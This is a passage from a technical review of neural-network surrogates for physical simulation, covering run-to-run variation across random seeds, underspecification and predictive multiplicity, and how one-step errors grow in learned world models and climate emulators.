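| Papadopoulos, error in the standard deviation of the bending | 500, 1,500 and 4,500 examples | 4.4% at 9,000 | 0.57% |
| Elasmi and colleagues, mean error of the corrections | Networks with 404 and 13,000 weights | 0.3% at 117,000 | 1.0% |

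The forecasts are off by factors of two to eight. In the first two cases, the largest model did better than forecast. In the third, its error was more than three times the forecast, so an engineer who trusted the forecast would have reported too small an error. Two to four points are too few for a good fit, and the networks in the third case differ in both width and depth. A careful study could do better, but it would have to show this by testing a forecast of its own.

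A law that passes this test can help researchers decide whether to train a larger network. They can also use it to estimate the average error of a somewhat larger network on inputs like those in the test set, but not the error of an individual prediction.

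## How much do separate training runs of the same model differ?

When researchers retrain a surrogate with a different random seed, its average error usually changes by between a few per cent and about 15%. If the surrogate is unstable, the error can change by a third or more. The number of rare failures varies more than the average error. In a surrogate for nuclear accidents, the number of failed cases ranged from 30 to 53 across four training runs whose average errors were within 10% of each other.

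### What the seed controls

The seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines the network's initial weights, the order of the training examples, and any other random choices during training.

For a PINN, the random choices set by the seed can include the collocation points. In *A Neural Network Approach to Learning Solutions*, Alphonse, Hintermüller and colleagues (2026) solve obstacle problems, such as finding the shape of a membrane stretched over an object. One network represents the solution, and a second is trained to find a function that exposes the first network's errors. The program draws 1,024 new random points before every update, or about 12 million over a run of 12,000 updates. The seed therefore affects the sampling error as well as the optimization error.

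Training runs with the same seed can still differ, because a computer's sum depends on the order in which it adds the terms. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice gives 16,777,216, since each 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 1s first and then the large number gives 16,777,218. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time. Software can enforce a fixed order, though this usually slows training, and a different processor or library version may still group the terms differently. A time limit on training also causes variation, since a slightly slower machine completes fewer updates.

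### How small differences grow

Suppose two copies of a network differ by a tiny amount $\delta$ in their weights, and both take a gradient descent step of size $\eta$. If the loss has curvature $\lambda$ in the direction of the difference, the step changes it to approximately

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\delta.$$

The difference shrinks if $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 2. It grows if the loss curves downward ($\lambda<0$) or if the step is too large for the curvature ($\eta\lambda>2$).

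A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, can show the effect. It computes $abx$, and training minimizes $(ab-1)^2$. Near $a=b=0$, the loss has a curvature of $-2$ along the line $a=b$. With a learning rate of $\eta=0.01$, each step multiplies a difference along that line by 1.02, so a difference of $10^{-7}$, about the size of a single-precision rounding error, reaches order 1 after roughly 800 steps. A run that starts with both weights slightly positive ends at $a=b=1$, and one that starts with both slightly negative ends at $a=b=-1$.

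Both runs end with $ab=1$, so their predictions are identical even though their weights are far apart. A modeller should therefore measure seed spread in the predictions. Separate runs of a larger network can also fit the training data but give different predictions on other inputs, particularly under new conditions.

Some training methods may never settle. Alphonse and colleagues alternate between improving the solution and improving the function that tests it, and they warn that such schemes can cycle or diverge even in simple examples. The result then depends partly on when training stops.

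### Measurements on time-dependent problems

In *Physics-Informed Time-Integrated DeepONet*, Mandl, Ricken and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how fast a field changes and used a conventional time-stepping formula to advance it. They compared this method with an autoregressive network, which predicts the next state directly and takes its own output as the next input. They trained each with five seeds on four equations and measured the errors on 500 test examples. The table gives the standard deviation between seeds at the end of the test period, as a percentage of the five-seed mean.

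| Equation | Rate network, average error | Rate network, worst error | Autoregressive, average error | Autoregressive, worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 15% | 26% | 36% | 53% |
| Burgers | 10% | 28% | 35% | 67% |
| Allen–Cahn | 2% | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 8% | 8% | 4% | 13% |

Mandl and colleagues conclude that the seed has little effect on their results. That is reasonable for the average error of the rate network, but less so for the worst errors or for the autoregressive network. In the last row, the autoregressive network's average error was 120% of the size of the solution, so all five runs failed to approximate the solution, and the low 4% there is not a sign of reliability.

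The main comparison used only one seed per method. For the Burgers equation, the autoregressive network had an average error of 0.94 with that seed, but 0.60 over five seeds. The rate network's error was 0.018 in both cases. Averaging over seeds therefore reduces the rate network's advantage from a factor of 52 to a factor of 33, which is still much too large for differences between seeds to explain.

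Smaller advantages of one model over another can disappear when the models are retrained with a different seed. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of surrogate that return a range of possible forecasts. Ensembles add random noise inside one network to produce different forecasts, while generative models turn random noise into a forecast step by step. They trained both kinds on four physical systems, then retrained all eight models on the same data with a second seed.

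On three of the systems, the error of a single prediction step changed by at most about 6% between seeds. On the fourth, a quantum fluid stirred by a laser, the seed determined which method was more accurate. The ensemble's error was 2.8% with the first seed and 3.0% with the second, while the generative model's error fell from 3.2% to 2.8%.

Their main finding on that system, that the ensemble gave more reliable uncertainty ranges than the generative model, held for both seeds. The average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the ranges was 0.04 for the ensemble with either seed, and 0.24 and 0.23 for the generative model. Some differences between seeds were larger in forecasts of 100 steps.

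Greenbury and colleagues also kept the original seed and generated new training data from the same simulators. Single-step errors changed by amounts similar to those in the seed test, and both methods had an error of 3.0% on the quantum fluid. Retraining with new seeds on one dataset therefore leaves out another source of variation of about the same size.

### Average errors and failure counts

Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest contrast between averages and failures in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*. Their surrogate imitates MAAP, a program that simulates severe accidents in nuclear power plants. It predicts ten quantities, including pressures, temperatures and water levels, every 15 minutes over a 72-hour accident, using its own earlier predictions as input.

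They trained the surrogate with four seeds and tested each version on the same 1,100 simulated accidents. The seed changed the initial weights, the order of the training data, and the random choice of when to replace a true input with the network's own prediction during training. They counted a test as failed if $R^2$ was below zero, meaning that predicting each quantity's average over time would have given a smaller squared error.

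| Seed | Mean error (% of each quantity's range) | Median $R^2$ | Failed accidents out of 1,100 | Temperature violations among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57 | 0.938 | 35 | 26 of 202 |
| 42 | 2.70 | 0.952 | 53 | 11 of 199 |
| 1 | 2.47 | 0.948 | 30 | 8 of 205 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 0.950 | 51 | 26 of 203 |

The mean error had a standard deviation across seeds of about 4% of its average, compared with 27% for the number of failures. Seed 42 had the best median but also the most failures, so a good median did not mean few failures.

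The last column comes from a screening test on 550 of the accidents. The screen accepts a prediction if its states stay close enough to the training data on average, and sends the other accidents to MAAP for a full simulation. With every seed, it accepted about 200 predictions. None of these had a negative $R^2$, but some missed the peak temperature at the reactor core's exit by more than 100 kelvin, or were wrong about whether or when that temperature crossed a critical value. The number of these violations ranged from 8 to 26 across seeds, with a relative standard deviation of 54%.

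A made-up example shows why counts of rare failures are so sensitive to small differences between runs. Suppose the errors on 1,100 cases follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a case fails if its error exceeds 7. About 25 cases fail. If another run has a mean of 5.2, only 4% higher, about 40 fail, because the shift pushes cases that were just below the limit over it.

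The counts also don't show which accidents failed in each run. If all the accidents that failed in the better runs were among the 53 that failed with seed 42, retraining would affect only those 53. If no accident failed with more than one seed, the four runs would have failed on 169 different accidents, or 15% of the test set.

### Is the variation harmless noise?

In 2023, Keller Jordan argued that much of the run-to-run variation in test accuracy is harmless. Jordan trained image classifiers many times and found that their accuracy varied noticeably on a particular test set, but much less across the population of images the test set came from. A run that scores well on one test set may therefore score about average on another.

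For a classifier with two classes, a short calculation predicts the size of this noise. For each image, let $p$ be the fraction of training runs that choose the first class. Assume that among images with the same $p$, a fraction $p$ really belong to that class. The chance that a run gets such an image wrong is then

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

For any one image, the variance between runs in whether the answer is right is $p(1-p)$, half that amount. If errors on different images are also independent, the variance of the accuracy on $n$ images is

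$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}.$$

With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation across training runs is 0.22 percentage points. A difference of that size between two runs is no reason to prefer either run.

But under the same assumptions, two runs disagree about an image with probability $2p(1-p)$, so their average rate of disagreement equals their error rate. In the example, they give different answers for about 1,000 of the 10,000 images, although their total numbers of correct answers typically differ by only about 30. This may not matter to someone who needs only an average, but an engineer relying on one prediction would get a different answer from another run in a tenth of cases.

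The nuclear surrogate's results allow a newer test of the claim that the variation is only noise. If its failures on different accidents were independent, with an average failure rate of 3.8%, the standard deviation of the count could be at most about

$$\sqrt{1100 \times 0.038 \times 0.962} \approx 6.3.$$

The actual value was 11.5. Four counts would be this spread out only about 2% of the time under independence, so some of the runs were probably worse than others, although four runs are too few to be sure. Testing all four on a new set of accidents would help settle the question, because seeds 42 and 2 should again have more failures if the difference is real.

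Repeated sampling from one trained model does not measure how much results vary between training seeds. Suppose three training seeds of a language model score 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on the same test, while resampling answers from one of the trained models changes its score by about 0.006. The standard deviation between the seeds is about 0.24, which is 40 times as large.

### How many seeds are enough

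The number of seeds needed depends on the question. The table assumes independent runs and, for the middle two columns, normally distributed results. Here $s$ is the standard deviation calculated from the runs.

| Seeds | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | 95% interval for the true mean | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 1 run in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.45s$ to $32s$ | $\pm 9.0s$ | 19% |
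| 4 | $0.57s$ to $3.7s$ | $\pm 1.6s$ | 34% |
| 5 | $0.60s$ to $2.9s$ | $\pm 1.2s$ | 41% |
| 10 | $0.69s$ to $1.8s$ | $\pm 0.7s$ | 65% |
| 50 | $0.84s$ to $1.25s$ | $\pm 0.3s$ | 99% |

Two seeds can be enough to show that a ranking is fragile, as they were for the quantum fluid, but they give a very poor estimate of the spread. Even with four seeds, the nuclear surrogate's estimated spread in mean error was 4%, but the true spread could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. The average number of failures over all possible seeds could be anywhere from 24 to 61.

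Four good runs are also weak evidence that bad ones are rare, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of bad runs is still 53%. After 50 good runs, it is about 6%.

Errors across runs are not normally distributed when training either works or breaks down. In Morrow and colleagues' vibrating-beam test, a few standard PINNs reached errors of about 0.1%, while the median run failed completely. A mean and standard deviation describe neither group, so the modeller should list every result and give the fraction of runs that failed.

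To detect a difference of one standard deviation between two methods 80% of the time, a modeller needs about 17 runs of each. Jeong and colleagues compared networks that use 10 or 30 previous time steps, with one run of each. The failure rates were 3.2% and 3.5%, a difference of three or four accidents. The standard deviation between seeds was 11.5 accidents, so the comparison can't show which setting is better. An earlier training method gave a larger gap, 9.7% against 19.8%, but those figures also came from single runs.

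Testing one seed on more cases does not show how much results vary between seeds. Jeong and colleagues report a failure rate of 3.2% for seed 0, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 4.4%. That interval reflects only the limited number of test accidents, and two of the other three seeds had failure rates above it, at 4.6% and 4.8%. They also point out that combining the four sets of predictions would not create 4,400 independent tests, because all four seeds were tested on the same accidents.

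Available computing time often limits the number of seeds. Greenbury and colleagues allowed up to 94 GPU-hours to train each of their eight main models once. Training each with fifty seeds would have taken up to 37,600 GPU-hours, nearly four times their entire allocation of 10,000.

### Why the best seed is not typical

Reporting only the best run makes a method look more accurate than it is, and the exaggeration grows with the number of runs. If errors are normally distributed, the best of four runs is on average 1.0 standard deviation better than the mean, the best of ten is 1.5 better, and the best of 50 is 2.2 better. A team that does more runs will therefore tend to report a lower error even if its method is no better.

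Which seed is best also depends on the measure. For the nuclear surrogate, seed 42 had the highest median $R^2$ but failed most often. Seed 1 had the fewest failures, with 30, which is 29% below the four-seed average. Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem by using seed 0 as their reference without selecting it for performance.

An engineer may still want to use the best network from several runs. The safe procedure is to choose it on validation data and then measure its error on test data that played no part in the choice. That error applies only to the chosen network, and someone who retrains the model once could get a result anywhere in the range across seeds.

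A single saved network can be unrepresentative even if nobody selected it. An older version of the nuclear surrogate failed on 9.7% of the test accidents. When Jeong and colleagues retrained it with four seeds, the new networks failed on between 11.2% and 17.2%, all worse than the saved one. If all five runs came from the same procedure, the saved one had a one-in-five chance of being the best.

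## Why do equally accurate models behave differently on new conditions?

Two models can score equally well on a test set and still make different predictions under conditions the test set doesn't cover, because neither training nor testing determined how they should behave there. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. They found such procedures in image recognition, medicine and language processing. Their simplest example is a two-parameter epidemic model.

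### Early case counts and the peak of an epidemic

The SIR model divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$). The first two groups change according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{I S}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I S}{N} - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person is infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $r = \beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore reveal $r$, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

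The peak depends on the average number of people that one case infects at the start, $R_0 = \beta D = 1 + rD$. The largest fraction of the population infected at one time is

$$1 - \frac{1+\ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

The table compares three parameter pairs with the same growth rate, $r = 0.1$ per day, in a population of one million with 10 initial infections.

| $D$ (days) | $\beta$ (per day) | $R_0$ | Infected on day 30 | Infected at the peak |
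|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 197 | 4,300 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 201 | 63,000 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 201 | 300,000 |

After a month, the three epidemics differ by four people, a difference too small to detect in noisy real case counts, but their peaks differ by a factor of 70.

The values of $\beta$ and $D$ that training returns depend on their starting values. The training error depends almost entirely on $r$, whose derivative is 1 with respect to $\beta$ but only $1/D^2$ with respect to $D$. If $D$ starts at 20, each step of gradient descent changes $\beta$ 400 times as much as $D$, so $D$ stays near 20. D'Amour and colleagues varied the starting value of $D$ and got widely different forecasts. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by adding outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

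### Overfitting and distribution shift

An ordinary test on held-out data doesn't detect underspecification, because all the equally accurate models do well on it. It does detect overfitting, since an overfitted model does well on its training data but badly on held-out data.

Distribution shift, a difference between the training conditions and the new ones, can cause failures even when training has only one best answer. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate model had to use them, and any model that did would do worse on images without marks.

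In an underspecified problem, only some of the equally accurate models rely on the right features. Models trained in the same way then fail to different degrees under new conditions, and D'Amour and colleagues use this variation as evidence of underspecification.

### Why more training need not bring the models together

Suppose the true response of a system is $y = 2x_1$. A second input, $x_2$, has no effect, but it equals $x_1$ in every training example. The model $ax_1 + bx_2$ fits the data perfectly whenever $a + b = 2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so it never changes $a - b$. A run that starts at $a=1$, $b=0$ ends at $a=1.5$, $b=0.5$, and one that starts at $a=0$, $b=1$ ends at $a=0.5$, $b=1.5$.

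Both models have zero error on any test set in which the two inputs are equal. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, they predict 1.5 and 0.5, but the correct answer is 2.

Finer grids reduce discretization error by bringing the results closer to one solution. In the two-input example, however, the loss is already zero and more examples of the same kind add no information, so the training problem does not determine the system's one correct answer.

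Real inputs are rarely perfectly correlated. In *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained a Fourier neural operator to predict how a pattern drifts and spreads in a fluid. In the training data, the drift speed and the diffusion coefficient had a correlation of 0.989. The network was accurate for similar combinations of the two inputs, but its error grew substantially when they varied independently.

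A linear model shows how little such data reveal about the separate effects. If the inputs have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the expected squared error is proportional to

$$(1+\rho)\,e_+^2 + (1-\rho)\,e_-^2,$$

where $e_+$ is the error in the inputs' combined effect and $e_-$ is the error in the difference between their effects. For $\rho = 0.989$, the first coefficient is 181 times the second. The data do determine the difference, but so weakly that a large error in it barely raises the loss. A better optimizer or much more data could still help in such a case, so the boundary between underspecification and the optimization and sampling errors is not sharp.

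PINNs are partly protected from this ambiguity. If the equation and its boundary and initial conditions have exactly one solution, only that solution meets those conditions with zero residual throughout the domain. Other functions can fit equally well only because training checks the residual at collocation points and not between them. Surrogates trained only on examples have no such protection outside the conditions those examples cover.

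### Image classifiers that differ only in their seeds

D'Amour and colleagues trained each model several times with small changes, usually only to the seed, and then ran stress tests, which each check one requirement on inputs chosen for that purpose. A stress test can compare subgroups of the test data, use a new kind of data, or change one feature of an input and measure how the prediction responds.

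The image recognition experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They also used 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The stress tests used heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

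| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The spread in accuracy across copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on standard ones. A copy's accuracy on standard images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. Extra data made BiT far more accurate, but accuracy still varied across its copies.

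Keller Jordan argues that differences between runs are mostly harmless noise, which fits the results on standard images. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear evidence that accuracy on these images varied more between copies than it would if errors were randomly distributed ($p = 0.20$ for ResNet-50). On ObjectNet, accuracy did vary more than that ($p = 0.002$), so some copies were better than others. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of standard images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

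### Medical images, language and patient records

The medical imaging results are less conclusive because they come from fewer copies and test images. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Only 287 photographs came from the unfamiliar camera, but the small sample does not easily explain the difference ($p = 0.007$). The calibration of two copies' risk estimates was similar for the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one.

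Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied in their accuracy on different skin types. Chance could explain the variation in three of the four groups tested, and the fourth had a $p$-value of 0.03. Four independent tests would produce at least one value that low by chance about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a real difference.

D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences were. The stress test compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking". They then correlated the difference between the two similarity scores with the share of women in each occupation.

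All 100 models rated similarity about equally well, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But their correlations with the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, the models were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate, but their correlations with the employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study had found about as wide a range among entirely different types of model.

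The clinical experiment used the records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, with five seeds for each of three designs, and all had similar accuracy on the standard test. They then shifted the recorded times of day in the test data and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell and varied more between networks, although these changes should hardly affect a network that relies on the patient's physiology. When two networks differed only in their seed, most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

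Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so geneticists group them into clusters and use one variant from each. The choice of variants barely affected accuracy for British people, whose data trained the models, but affected it much more for people of other ancestry. The rank correlation between the models' accuracies in the two groups was only 0.135.

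### What the random-feature analysis proves

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a network simple enough for exact formulas. It has one hidden layer, whose weights $W$ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights $\theta$:

$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Wx).$$

The true function is linear and the data contain no noise. If there are more neurons than training examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit the data exactly, and training yields the smallest one. The formulas apply in the limit where the numbers of neurons, examples and inputs all grow in fixed proportion.

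In that limit, two networks with different random weights have the same mean-square error $R$ on ordinary inputs, but their errors are nearly unrelated. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two errors, the mean-square difference between the networks is

$$\overline{(h_1-h_2)^2} = 2R - 2\,\overline{h_1h_2}.$$

This equals $2R$ when the errors are uncorrelated, and the calculated value is close to $2R$ over a wide range of network sizes.

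The networks also have different weaknesses. Suppose every input moves by a small fixed amount $x_0$. If $\beta_0$ is the true slope and $b$ is the network's average slope, the mean-square error becomes

$$R + \big((\beta_0 - b)\cdot x_0\big)^2.$$

For example, if a network has an error of $R = 0.045$ and its slope is wrong by 0.3 in one direction, moving the inputs by 1 in that direction adds 0.09 to the error, which triples it. The same shift doesn't affect a second network whose slope is wrong only in a perpendicular direction. D'Amour and colleagues found shifts that roughly tripled the error of one network and barely changed the error of others. One step of their derivation is only a sketch, but simulations with 80 inputs agreed with the formulas.

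The analysis shows that models with equal test error can differ in robustness, and that random choices in training can determine where a model is weak. D'Amour and colleagues chose each shift using the weights of the network it was meant to degrade, so the analysis does not show that real conditions change in such damaging directions.

### The Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity

In 2001, Leo Breiman called the underlying problem the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the loss of the best model or of a satisfactory reference model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right tolerance depends on the application. Listing the whole set is generally intractable, according to *Model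 Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), so researchers usually study a sample of it.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the number of near-optimal models from predictive multiplicity, which is how much those models disagree on individual inputs. Models can also make the same prediction for different reasons. Much of this research concerns decisions about people. If one model rejects a loan application that an equally accurate model would approve, the applicant has reason to call the rejection arbitrary. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) extends predictive multiplicity to time series, where equally accurate models can forecast different trajectories.

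Accuracy on ordinary test data limits how much two models can disagree on that data. If two surrogates each have a root-mean-square error of 1%, the root-mean-square difference between their predictions is at most 2%, by the triangle inequality. Test accuracy doesn't limit their disagreement under new conditions, where underspecification can make it much larger.

Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, propose a way to check whether one training run is typical. They compare the distribution of a classifier's raw outputs with the average distribution over many runs, and calculate what fraction of the test points they would have to discount for the two to match. They found this measure more informative than accuracy alone. However, two networks with the same output distribution can still disagree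 about individual inputs, and the method covers only the conditions in the test set.

### Evidence from scientific surrogates

An ocean model with a coarse grid cannot resolve eddies, so it needs a separate formula for their effect on the flow. Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna (2025), in *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models*, trained two networks to predict this effect, using data from one depth at a grid spacing of 0.9 degrees. Both had an $R^2$ of 0.81 on held-out data. On a 0.4-degree grid, one scored 0.87 and the other −2.71, so the second network's squared error was 3.7 times that of predicting the average. That network still got the pattern roughly right but made the eddies' effect far too strong.

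The successful network has the correct physical units built in:

$$\hat T = \Delta^2\,|X|^2\;\text{NN}\!\left(\frac{X}{|X|}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the grid spacing, $X$ is a list of velocity gradients and NN is the trained neural network. Going from 0.9 to 0.4 degrees reduces $\Delta^2$ about fivefold, so the prediction shrinks automatically. The other network received $\Delta$ as an ordinary input and had to learn its effect from spacings of mostly 50 to 100 km, but spacings on the finer grid are mostly 22 to 44 km.

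These networks differ in design, so the comparison is broader than retraining with new seeds. Perezhogin and colleagues also varied the seed and found almost no effect on $R^2$. When they ran the retrained networks inside an idealized ocean simulation, the kinetic energy also hardly changed, but the size of the networks' effect on the average currents varied by up to 50%. They saw no such sensitivity in a realistic global ocean model.

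Test accuracy was also a poor predictor of stability in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026), which used networks to represent cloud processes inside the climate model ICON. One network with an $R^2$ of 0.67 kept the simulation stable for five days, while another with an $R^2$ of 0.68 kept it stable for two months. The networks differed in size and in the amount of training data.

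Other behaviour varies much less between designs or seeds. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) tested several network designs inside a climate model and found nearly identical average biases. Extra input variables improved every design's test accuracy, but their effect on the full simulation depended on the design. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports that errors in a stand-alone climate emulator's long-term average varied by less than 20% across four seeds.

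### Is it only distribution shift under another name?

All the failures described here appeared when conditions changed, but distribution shift alone does not explain why copies trained on the same data react differently. The remedy can also differ. A model that ignores informative ink marks must lose some accuracy on the training conditions, whereas correcting an underspecified model may not reduce it at all. For example, when D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney-injury network without the time stamps, it did just as well on the standard test.

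The random seed explains very little of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy on pixelated images. Pixelation reduced average accuracy by 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between copies trained with different seeds was only 2.4 points.

Underspecification could still cause a failure that all copies share, if the training procedure always favours the same kind of solution. Perezhogin and colleagues found, for example, that ocean networks with different seeds made highly correlated errors, so retraining the failing design would probably not have fixed the problem. Yet a different design with the same test accuracy worked. D'Amour and colleagues accept that changing only the seed underestimates the range of solutions that fit the data.

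### What stress tests can miss

A stress test can reveal only the kind of difference its designer thought to look for. D'Amour and colleagues' own results support this objection. Across 100 BERT-based models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, a model's accuracy on one stress test usually did little to predict its accuracy on another. Passing several tests is therefore limited evidence that a model will meet an untested requirement. D'Amour and colleagues recommend designing tests for each application instead of relying on a standard set.

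Physical surrogates have an advantage here because known physics supplies many requirements. A modeller can check whether a surrogate conserves mass, respects symmetries and gives the right answer in simple limiting cases.

Comparing several trained models under the intended conditions requires no reference solution and no guess about what might go wrong. If two models' predictions differ by $d$, at least one of them has an error of $d/2$ or more. But models that agree may still be wrong, since they may share the same error.

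### Do constraints or more varied data remove the problem?

Training on more conditions can in principle remove these differences, because a problem with enough conditions to single out one model is no longer underspecified. Perezhogin and colleagues fixed the failing ocean network by adding the missing resolutions and depths to its training data. Building in the correct units achieved much the same result with less data.

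Yao and colleagues repaired their drift-and-diffusion network without new data. They held both troublesome inputs at fixed reference values $s_0$ inside the network $G$ and added the known effect $\Gamma$ of changing them to their actual values $s$:

$$f(u,s) = G(u,s_0) + \Gamma(u;s_0,s).$$

After fine-tuning on the original data, the average error after 100 steps fell from 0.0784 to 0.0082 for input combinations far from the training data. The test was favourable because $\Gamma$ was the exact effect of both inputs over one time step. In climate emulators, with only an approximate formula for the direct effect of carbon dioxide, the error fell by 18% to 32% under the most extreme changes.

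A constraint determines only the behaviour it addresses. The ocean network with the correct units worked on new grids, but its effect on the average currents in the idealized simulation still depended on the seed. Removing an input may not remove its influence either. D'Amour and colleagues found that a network could still infer the time of day with 85% accuracy, which suggests other parts of the patient records contain the same information.

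Averaging many models removes the spread but not necessarily the error. In the two-input example, the models predicted 1.5 and 0.5. Their average, 1.0, is further from the correct value of 2 than the better model's prediction. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes other methods that reduce disagreement, though some of them also lower accuracy.

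## How do these errors appear in learned world models run for many steps?

A learned world model uses its own predictions as input, so an error at one step affects all later steps. Depending on the system, these errors can die out, add up or grow exponentially, and single-step tests do not show which will happen. Two models with the same short-term error can therefore behave very differently after a thousand steps. When a model is used to choose actions, a search for the best plan also tends to find plans whose results the model predicts too favourably.

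### How one-step errors accumulate

Let $F$ be the true rule that takes one state to the next, and let $G$ be the learned model. Suppose a single prediction by $G$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and one application of $F$ multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$. If $x_t$ is the true state, $\hat x_t$ the predicted state and $e_t$ the distance between them, then

$$e_{t+1} = |G(\hat x_t)-F(x_t)| \le |G(\hat x_t)-F(\hat x_t)| + |F(\hat x_t)-F(x_t)| \le \varepsilon + L\,e_t.$$

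Starting from the correct state and repeating this $T$ times gives

$$e_T \le \varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}.$$

After 50 steps, the bound is about $1{,}160\,\varepsilon$ for $L=1.1$ and $50\,\varepsilon$ for $L=1$. For $L=0.9$, it stays below $10\,\varepsilon$ for any number of steps.

A test set measures $\varepsilon$ only on recorded states. A model running on its own output may drift to unfamiliar states where its one-step error is larger, and the bound calculated from the test set then no longer holds.

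When the bound holds, it is often pessimistic. It describes the worst case, in which every error has the largest possible size, all errors push the same way, and the system expands by the factor $L$ at every step. If the errors are independent and have random signs, the typical error after 50 steps with $L=1.1$ is about $256\,\varepsilon$, while the bound is about $1{,}160\,\varepsilon$. Many systems also expand differences at some steps and shrink them at others. If the factor alternates between 1.5 and 0.6, the error never exceeds $25\,\varepsilon$, but the bound with $L=1.5$ is more than a billion times $\varepsilon$ after 50 steps. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) uses a finer version of the bound, which multiplies each step's error by the expansion factors of the later steps.

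In a chaotic system, each step multiplies the error by an average factor greater than 1, so the error grows until the prediction is no closer to the truth than a randomly chosen state. Making the model more accurate only delays this. If the average factor is 1.1, reducing the one-step error tenfold gives about 24 more useful steps.

Ko (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, points out that exact long-term prediction is unattainable in chaotic systems, so researchers compare long-run statistics instead. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) lists the shape of the set of states the system keeps returning to, how much time it spends in each part of that set, and the average rates at which nearby states separate.

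A model with a small one-step error can still produce the wrong statistics when run for many steps. *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) considers models that match both the values and the derivatives of the true rule. Under suitable assumptions, a predicted trajectory then stays close to some true trajectory, but that trajectory may be an unusual one with the wrong averages. Similarly, a fair coin can land heads 1,000 times in a row, which gives the wrong frequency of heads.

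### A climate emulator run for 1,000 years

*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* tests a learned model over very long runs. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released the model, ACE2.5-ERA5, in November 2026. It predicts the global atmosphere's state one day ahead. They trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional weather model. The user supplies the sea surface temperature, sea ice and carbon dioxide (CO2) concentration at every step.

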